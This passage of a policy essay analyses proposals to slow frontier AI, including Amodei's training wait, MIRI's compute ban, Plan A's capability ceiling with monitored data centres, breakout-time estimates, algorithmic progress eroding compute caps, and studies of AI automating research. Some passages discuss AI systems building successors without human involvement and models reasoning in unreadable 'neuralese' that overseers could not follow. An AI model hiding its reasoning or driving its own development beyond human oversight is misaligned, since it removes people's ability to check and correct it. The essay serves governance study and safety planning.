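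Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a significantly stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without human understanding or involvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment.

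Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has modelled how much time these measures would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. A 14-day wait would delay the first by two weeks and the second by four. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, because the company would continue its research in the meantime.

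The wait adds almost nothing to breakout time, because the stronger model already exists when the wait begins and a company that breaks the rule only has to start using it. Outsiders would probably learn of the violation from the evaluators inside the company, if they learned of it at all.

Amodei's law would also bind only companies under American jurisdiction. In September he proposed coordinating with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports, but in his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry that merely slowing development would let China win by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

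Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Domestic rules could lengthen that lead somewhat. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too.

International proposals would bind governments as well. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses compute to identify which developers need close supervision. An international network of AI safety institutes would audit those developers and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out Plan A, which relies on an agreed ceiling on what AI systems can do.

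| Proposal | What stops development | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies and the Seoul commitments | The company finds that a model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. | Companies that made the promise |
| Amodei's outline | The government finds an unacceptable risk, or a threshold crossed without enough safety and security. | Companies under US law |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | International auditors find an unacceptable risk. | Member states and their developers |
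| Plan A | Models reach the ceiling that the governments have agreed. | The United States and China first, then other countries |

### Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario that runs to 2040. Its six authors, including Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan starts much like a compute ban. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, adds that the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. The two countries move nearly all chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, although the authors expect them to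 miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips.

After the negotiations, training resumes, and the stock of chips keeps growing. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train models up to the ceiling in monitored data centres. They publish their algorithms and training methods but keep the weights secure.

In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities when it reaches about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The governments wait until they are confident that they can align more powerful AI, which the authors think might happen around 2040. If it takes longer, they can continue the pause indefinitely.

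Plan A therefore combines the two approaches. Development pauses at a set capability level, and inspectors verify the pause by counting and monitoring chips. The dangerous model is a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. A violator would reach it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than people could. The breakout time is roughly how long that explosion takes.

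Plan A calls for AI to keep improving during the slowdown, mostly through more chips instead of better algorithms. Governments can inspect and guard chips, but a leaked algorithm helps every hidden project. Plan A makes this problem worse by requiring companies to publish their methods, so it calls for those methods to improve slowly.

More compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. Today's models often reason in written words, which people can read and check. A model that reasons in internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", might get the same result with less compute, but nobody could follow its reasoning. If chips are plentiful, governments can ban neuralese and developers can still reach the same capability. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the most detailed criticism of the plan, accepts that this is a big advantage.

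The authors have other reasons not to halt immediately and indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deals with Russia and Iran as evidence that agreements between rivals may not last. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a halt, until someone could train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. If a slowdown can last only ten or twenty years, the authors would rather have AI systems that can help solve the problem during that time.

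One author estimates the chance of a great future at 95 percent under a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50 percent under a ten-year uniform slowdown that uses harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of the trigger, because they compare a plan that governments carry out well with a deliberately crude one. Both slowdowns also last ten years, while Scher and colleagues want a ban that could last for decades.

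The 95 percent estimate also applies only if the deal holds, and a co-author estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about the plan itself. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt it. The authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

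### What builds up before the trigger

The main objection to a capability trigger is that a state can lawfully gather nearly everything it needs for a breakout, including trained staff and models just below the threshold.

Westover compares waiting for dangerous models to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Models that are nearly dangerous are also worth stealing, and a thief who copies one starts from the same point as its developer, whether or not the thief's government has signed an agreement.

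Plan A adds to this problem because it lets the stock of chips grow enormously. Forethought calculates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If an explosion takes a time *T*₀ with the chips of 2030, then with *k* times as many chips it takes

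*T* = *T*₀ × 5^(−log₁₀ *k*).

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. If other states needed a month to detect and stop it, the agreement would no longer protect them by 2033.

The last figure, 14 hours, is probably too low. A commenter on the cross-posted version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research takes a fixed time no matter how many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce results. If a tenth of the year consisted of such waiting and the formula held for the rest, the explosion would take 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. Even 50 days would leave governments very little time to establish what has happened and respond.

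Algorithms also accumulate, because Plan A lets researchers study methods that governments consider too dangerous to use, as long as they publish what they find. A violator could then adopt all the banned methods at once. Each year more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to try this, so there would be more possible violators to watch.

A capability trigger does not have to allow all this growth. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan favours a variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Restricting chips would keep overt breakouts slower, but better algorithms would make hidden chips more dangerous.

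### Data centres within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Kokotajlo said in the interview with Rodriguez that a renewed race might begin with ten or a hundred times as much compute as it would have had without the deal. Plan A therefore proposes to make the growth reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, the owner could destroy the chips as it left, and the rival could destroy them if the owner did not. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running.

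The deal would use these locations because neither country could expect to defend its data centres there. If the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them or decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble. Each country would also keep a smaller reserve of chips out of its rival's reach, sized to match the balance of power before the deal. Forethought gives the shares as 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else.

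A breakout with the full stock would still be fast, so this reply works only if other states destroy the stock before the violator finishes, forcing it to continue with its reserve. Forethought doubts that they would detect the violation and act quickly enough. A violator could tamper with the monitoring equipment, disable the shutdown mechanisms in advance, and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Banning the owner's military forces from the area around the sites would help with the last problem.

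Even a successful strike would not fully restore the earlier situation. It would destroy chips, but the violator would keep its algorithms and could copy its model weights to a safe place first. By the late 2030s, those weights might belong to a model as capable as the best human experts. Starting from that model, the violator could probably break out faster with its reserve of chips than it could have with the same number in 2030.

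Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would have to expect the United States to destroy Chinese ones in return. If it joined the race instead, both countries would keep their chips. The fear of retaliation that discourages attacks in nuclear deterrence would therefore discourage states from enforcing this agreement.

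China would have a further reason to hesitate. In 2040 it would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent, so China would have more than half as much as the United States. After mutual destruction it would have a tenth as much. The violator could also rebuild quickly if it kept its chip factories and AI-powered industry, so the other side would have to destroy those too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy.

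As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. But that would make false alarms more dangerous, and an intelligence explosion is hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, notes that radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, while evidence of an intelligence explosion would come from experts who often disagree. A state that depended less on AI chips than its rival might also start the destruction deliberately to gain an economic advantage.

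The same critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders settle such a dispute by bargaining and threatening each other. A member of the Plan A team replied that they would welcome a better procedure and that even the loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but governments are unlikely to put their data centres at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes.

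Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres would tempt countries to seize or attack them first, and might push an owner to act before losing them. Canada and Mongolia are also sovereign countries with their own interests. The arrangement would be even harder if a third power caught up. Europe, for example, would presumably have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could stop a European breakout on its own.

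Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards starting the other way round, by freezing the stock of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Better algorithms would be more likely to leak to hidden projects, and models might become harder to oversee. But governments could add chips later if this went badly. If they built the chips first and then found they could not reliably destroy a violator's data centres, they would have to persuade their own countries to give up enormously valuable property.

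Several of the people who wrote Plan A also want to slow AI down well before it reaches the plan's ceiling. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 AI companies spend at most 15 percent of their compute on making models more capable. They estimate this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up Plan A or MIRI's ban. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate with China.

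## The case for choosing the limit by the breakout time it leaves

Compute bans and capability triggers both start with a limit, and the breakout time follows from it. Governments could instead first decide how much time they need to catch and stop a violator, then set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least that long to reach a dangerous model. The Iran negotiators did this when they chose a breakout time of one year and then calculated how many centrifuges and kilograms of uranium Iran could have.

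A proposal from September 2026 applies this method to AI, with a target breakout time of at least two to three years. It counts a model as dangerous if it can improve AI with no human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, or if it can help people carry out a biological attack, for example by creating and releasing a new deadly virus. The breakout time has to end when a model first gains either ability. MIRI's draft treaty counts only superintelligence, which presumably comes later, as dangerous. A three-year breakout time therefore requires a stricter limit under the proposal's definition than under MIRI's.

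### Why two to three years

The proposal treats one year as the minimum breakout time governments need, because they react slowly and many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year. This is a rather arbitrary basis for the number. Krepon (2013) gives a better reason to want a long breakout time in *How Long an “Interim”?*, which discusses the interim nuclear deal with Iran. Krepon argued that extra time helps intelligence analysts, who need it to piece together systematic evidence of cheating, more than it helps military action.

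The rest of the target is a margin for error. If governments aim for three years of breakout time and their estimate is three times too high, they still have one year, whereas a one-year target would leave them four months.

A simple model shows how much the margin matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true breakout time is between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate, with errors equally likely in both directions. The chance that the true time is under a year is then 5 percent with a three-year target, about 15 percent with a two-year target, and 50 percent with a one-year target. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how large the errors are.

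### The last stretch is the shortest

AI models already speed up the development of their successors, and stronger models speed it up more. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should therefore take less time than the fifth before it. Suppose the step from 60 to 80 percent of the way takes twelve months, and the step from 80 to 100 percent takes six. A model at 80 percent may be harmless in itself, but a limit there would leave a breakout time of only six months, compared with eighteen for a limit at 60 percent.

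The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each kilogram of bomb material takes the same work no matter how much a state already has. That is true, but the work remaining also depends on how pure the state's uranium already is, and enriching it to 60 percent takes 97 percent of the work needed to reach bomb grade. The Iran deal is therefore a better precedent than the proposal assumes.

Enrichment goes faster near the end because little is left to remove, while the centrifuges work at the same speed throughout, whereas AI development goes faster because the systems being developed speed up the work. Nobody can calculate by how much they do so.

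### Trading models against chips

Breakout time depends on the model a violator starts from and the chips it can use, so governments can reach the same target with different combinations of the two. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and *N* chips might leave as much time as one that permits Anthropic's weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and 2*N* chips.

The example is exact if a violator starting from the weaker model has twice as much work to do, and if twice as many chips do the work twice as fast. Doubling the chips probably speeds up the work by less than that. Plan A estimates that doubling the compute makes an intelligence explosion only 1.6 times faster, in which case governments that chose the weaker model could permit 2.7*N* chips.

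Cutting chips gains less time under the Plan A estimate than it would if breakout time were inversely proportional to the number of chips. Governments would have to remove almost four-fifths of the chips, rather than two-thirds, to extend breakout time from one year to three.

In addition, the exchange holds only for an overt breakout. In the next table, the violator has hidden 0.6*N* chips, which the official limit does not affect, and breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips in use.

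| Permitted model | Permitted chips | Overt breakout with the permitted chips | Covert breakout with the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | *N* | 3 years | 5 years |
| Weaker | 2*N* | 3 years | 10 years |

Governments that worry mainly about secret projects should therefore prefer a weaker model and more chips. This also helps against theft, because anyone who steals the weights gets a weaker model.

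The chip limit has to apply to countries as well as companies. The proposal would cap the chips that any one entity may hold, but a government that breaks out can seize the chips of every company on its territory.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) examine a related choice between two policies for slowing AI companies down. One caps compute for capability research, like the cap Larsen and Dean propose. The other makes the companies' researchers use models that are some months old, or bars them from using models above a fixed level. Lifland and Romeo Dean consider the cap about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately while the restriction on models has more benefits in the long term.

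### A limit that moves

Even if a pause restricts research on more efficient algorithms, over the years somebody would probably do some of it illegally and publish the results. A fixed limit would then leave less breakout time than governments had planned for.

Suppose a leaked method makes every chip 20 percent more productive. A breakout that would have taken 36 months now takes 30. Governments can restore the original time by switching off a sixth of the chips, or by withdrawing the strongest permitted model and returning to a weaker one that leaves a violator with 20 percent more work to do.

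If someone publishes the weights of a model above the limit, withdrawing models no longer helps because anyone can start from the published one. Governments can then restore the breakout time only by cutting chips. If the published model leaves a third less work to do than the strongest permitted one, governments have to remove a third of the chips under the proportional rule, or 44 percent on the Plan A estimate.

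Officials could also lower the limits under MIRI's draft, but a breakout target would require them to do so once a violator could build dangerous AI in less time than before, even if no new model was dangerous.

### Deleting models that already exist

By the proposal's estimate, the most advanced models in September 2026 were only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement at the pace of progress then. That is less than the target, so freezing AI at that level would not be enough. The proposal calls for deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models, because they could greatly speed up AI research even if they could not yet do it alone. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the list would now be longer.

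Companies can delete these models because they keep the weights on their own servers, and users only send requests to those servers. Deletion would also set back competitors who train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation.

But deleting models cannot move the starting point below the best model anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), puts that model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Adding three months to the proposal's estimate gives 15 to 27 months, so deleting every closed model might reach the two-year target but not the three-year one. Cuts in chips would have to add the remaining time. A lone violator would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry does now, which would give governments some extra time.

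Deletion also achieves little if the developer can train the model again. The developer already knows the method, and with 100,000 H100-equivalents it could repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Governments would therefore have to restrict chips even if they required deletion. They would also have to worry about hidden copies, which become more valuable once everyone else has deleted theirs.

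### The margins AI companies use

AI companies have some experience with safety margins, because they test models early to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold before safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in methods), which was larger than the fourfold increase it allowed between tests.

Such a buffer does not guarantee a fixed amount of time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A sixfold buffer would last ten months at the first rate and five at the second. The buffer would therefore run out soonest when AI had begun to speed up its own development, which is a good argument for defining the margin as a length of time.

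Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. Under the current policy, which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

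The policy's threshold for automated AI research comes late for a limit meant to preserve breakout time. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A model that can replace the whole staff is already dangerous, or nearly so, by the September proposal's definition. Anthropic notes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

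Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to using a margin measured in time. The company sets alert thresholds meant to signal when a model might reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. In April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels, which cover significant risks that appear before a model reaches the critical levels.

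These margins give a company notice about its own next model, but they do not measure how fast a hostile government could advance with stolen weights and all the chips in its country. Reaching a threshold also does not necessarily stop development. Google DeepMind, for example, can keep developing a model that reaches the company's critical level for AI research, provided it judges that the weights are adequately secured.

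### An estimate that nobody can check

Nobody can know the true breakout time unless somebody breaks out. Anthropic could not predict the right buffer for its own models, and governments would have the harder task of predicting how long a rival's secret project would take.

But the other approaches rest on similar guesses. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is safe only if a dangerous model is far enough away, and an early capability trigger is safe only if the warning comes soon enough. Critics can at least correct a stated estimate. Governments could also test part of it by giving a trusted team a permitted model and a fixed number of chips in a guarded data centre, then measuring its progress over a few months. The test would reveal less about the final stretch, where progress should be fastest, and the team's discoveries could leak.

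Until such tests exist, the estimates come from disputed forecasts. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate to assess Amodei's proposed wait. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back. These figures depend on one group's model, and forecasters with other views of how AI speeds up research could get quite different figures.

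Governments can respond to such disagreement by planning for the shorter estimates. The three-year target is meant to do this, but it ensures one year only if the estimate is at most three times too high. If the estimate might be ten times too high, governments would need a ten-year target to be sure of one year. The limit would then be so low that the approach would differ little from MIRI's ban, so it offers an alternative only if forecasters can narrow the range of estimates.

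The parties would also have reasons to distort the estimate. The country with the best models would want a long estimate so that it could keep them, while its rival would want a short one that forced their deletion. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the two governments would probably treat every technical dispute as a dispute about which country is ahead. A state that had secretly found a faster method would also have a reason to hide it, since its true breakout time would be shorter than the official estimate.

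The Iran deal suggests a partial remedy. Its limits applied to centrifuges and uranium, so inspectors could identify a violation without agreeing on a breakout time. An AI agreement could list permitted models and numbers of chips, and a joint technical staff could recalculate these limits on fixed dates by an agreed formula. Most of the bargaining would then be over the formula and its inputs. The arrangement would not reveal secret methods, so the margin would have to cover those as well.

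Lowering the limit would be harder still, because governments would have to give up chips and models they already own and their economies depend on. Arms control offers a discouraging precedent for leaving such changes to later talks. The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile launchers but, as Krepon points out, failed to deal with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. Both countries could therefore add warheads without adding launchers, much as developers can use better algorithms to get more out of the same chips. The next treaty took seven years to negotiate, amid constant accusations of Soviet cheating.

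An AI agreement could avoid some of this by making reductions automatic unless the parties vote to stop them. It could also start with a breakout time of three years and require cuts only when the estimate falls below two years, so that small advances would not reopen negotiations. Governments would find it easier to switch chips off under joint guard than to destroy them, since they could get the chips back if the estimate rose. But a government that expected to lose the use of its chips would have a reason to hide some first.

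## How long the forbidden step would take

A breakout involves several kinds of work, and how long each takes depends on who is breaking out. A government that seizes its own companies' data centres starts with chips, staff and strong models, while a secret project may have to assemble all three.

### The stages of a breakout

The state first has to gather chips. In an overt breakout it can seize them within days, including chips that AI companies don't use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but much of their share ran cloud services and recommendation systems. A government could redirect such chips to training, although some would lack fast enough connections. A secret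 project has to divert or smuggle its chips and find a building with enough power, which could easily take a year.

Next, the state needs methods: a network design, the right data and a training procedure. A leading developer has these for its current models, and a state without such a developer can use published research or steal what it lacks. If existing methods are not good enough to produce a dangerous model, someone has to find better ones.

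Researchers then test the methods, usually by training small models and comparing the results. More chips let them run more experiments at once, but do less to shorten a chain of experiments in which each result determines what to try next.

In the main training run, or pretraining, the model learns by predicting huge amounts of text and other data. Developers then train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

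Training after pretraining can improve a model a great deal. In Anthropic's own data, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on the company's measure of pretraining but 130, 133 and 140 on its index of overall capability. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the new version overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index that combines many tests.

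A state can do some of this work in parallel, for example by running experiments while it builds a larger site. Breakout time is therefore the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, which is usually less than the total for all the stages. A state that already has a nearly dangerous model may need only some experiments and more training.

### The main training run

The main run is the easiest stage to calculate. If the model needs *F* FLOP, and the state has *n* chips that each have a top speed of *s* FLOP per second, the run takes

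*t* = *F* / (*n* × *s* × *u*).

Here *u* is the utilisation, the share of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. At 40 percent utilisation, it delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside declared sites, deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and slightly higher utilisation.

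| H100s in use | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 19 months |

The figure of 10^26 FLOP is only a placeholder for the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If training took 10^28 FLOP, even a violator with 500,000 chips would need a year and a half, and other states would have that long to respond. If it took 10^26, the same violator could restart after three failed runs and still finish within a month.

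Very large clusters also lose time to broken chips and slow connections, so the shortest times in the table are underestimates. But halving the utilisation would only extend the run on 500,000 chips from six days to twelve. Unless the dangerous model needs far more than 10^26 FLOP, the breakout time of a state with plenty of chips depends mostly on how long it needs to find methods, test them and train the model further after the main run.

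For a state with few chips, the run can account for most of the breakout time. A secret project with 10,000 H100s would spend more than nine months on it, during which the site would draw power and might attract attention. Cutting the required compute by a factor of ten would save such a project more than eight months, but the state with 500,000 chips only about five days.

### How better methods erode a fixed cap

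Algorithmic progress cuts the required compute every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many tests on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a model takes *F*₀ FLOP today, then at that rate a model of equal capability takes

*F* = *F*₀ × 6^(−*t*)

after *t* years. What takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and 10^24 after about 2.6. A cap of 10^24 would then permit what had been a hundred times too large when governments agreed on it. Sixteen H100s could train the model in five years instead of 500.

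The rate matters a great deal. At threefold a year the same erosion takes 4.2 years, and at tenfold it takes two.

Scher and colleagues list two strong models from 2025 that slightly exceeded their limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. With sixfold progress a year, models of equal capability would have come under the limit after nine and eleven months, respectively. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at the limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

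Anthropic published evidence of this trend in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability.

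Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some strong models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported California's AI law SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25. With algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, the threshold must fall tenfold about every 15 months to keep covering equally capable models.

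backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A in particular lets companies publish their algorithms, on the theory that inspectors will monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer chips than its authors assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. One reply concludes that hidden projects would be easier than the authors thought, so the pause could not last as long.

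In another, more cautious reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. In his example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger model would take more. These inputs are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. The ability to train today's models with little compute threatens an agreement only if those models are close to dangerous.

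The disclosure also covers only the compute that went into each finished model. A company runs many experiments before it knows how to train a model with so little compute, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A violator would also need compute for such experiments unless it stole the method.

### Whether the progress would continue under a ban

The sixfold estimate covers years when companies had ever more chips for experiments and researchers could try whatever they liked. A strict ban would change both conditions, so progress would probably slow. If it slowed to twofold a year, a hundredfold gain would take 6.6 years, and at 1.5-fold a year it would take more than eleven. Nobody has good evidence about which rate to expect.

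History suggests that scarce compute holds back ideas as well as their use. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that more hardware for experiments might have let algorithmic ideas mature sooner. It quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who reviewed thirty years of neural network research in 1990 and blamed slow computers for keeping the networks small.

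Some improvements show their full benefit only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who could run only small experiments might see the small gain and drop the idea. Even if they kept it, nobody who stayed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would get the full gain.

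Davidson concludes that such methods make it harder for AI to speed up its own development while the number of chips stays fixed, but probably not by much, given his guess about how companies measure their progress. The effect could be larger under a ban, because the rules would keep researchers from ever testing at full scale.

Years of small experiments could also help an overt violator, because they might produce several ideas that nobody had been allowed to test in a large run. A government that seized 100,000 chips could test them all, and some might prove far more valuable than the small experiments had indicated. The government would still need time to find out which ones worked, so a longer experimental stage would offset part of the gain.

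Much useful research needs very little compute, however. MIRI's draft requires approval only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. In *TasteVal*, a recent test of AI systems as researchers, each attempt at a research problem uses at most 40 hours on a single H100. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could support about 3,500 such attempts a year.

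The compute limits would therefore not stop small-scale research on better methods. The draft's separate restrictions on research would have to do that, and they are much harder to verify because ideas are not physical things that inspectors can count. If the restrictions worked only partly, a cap of 10^24 might remain effective for five or ten years, but probably not for the several decades that MIRI thinks an agreement might need. The coalition would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would sometimes learn of a new method only after a violator had used it.

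### AI systems that do the research

The estimates so far are based on people doing the research. If AI systems could do it, a violator might finish the remaining work much faster, and a small team could do the work of a large one. Companies already use AI heavily in their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026. The article distinguishes three kinds of work, which are carrying out a task that someone else has specified, designing the approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on.

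Faster coding alone speeds up AI development only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimates that AI tools made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because compute for experiments also limits progress. If everything except engineering took as long as before, these figures imply that even instant engineering would less than double the rate of progress.

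Newer models help more. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. This was a pilot with one task. It compared the models only with each other, so it does not show how much either would add to unaided work.

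The larger question is whether AI can choose better experiments, because that would get more out of a fixed number of chips. Two studies from October 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same budget of 40 H100-hours, and the best human attempt at each task served as the benchmark.

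Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best experts' results with 2.3 times less compute. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary a lot between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it had doubled every 14 months.

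*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a much less impressive result. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 75 times as many as *TasteVal* allowed. Each model had to invent a new way to train an existing model further. Epoch compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper that introduced that method.

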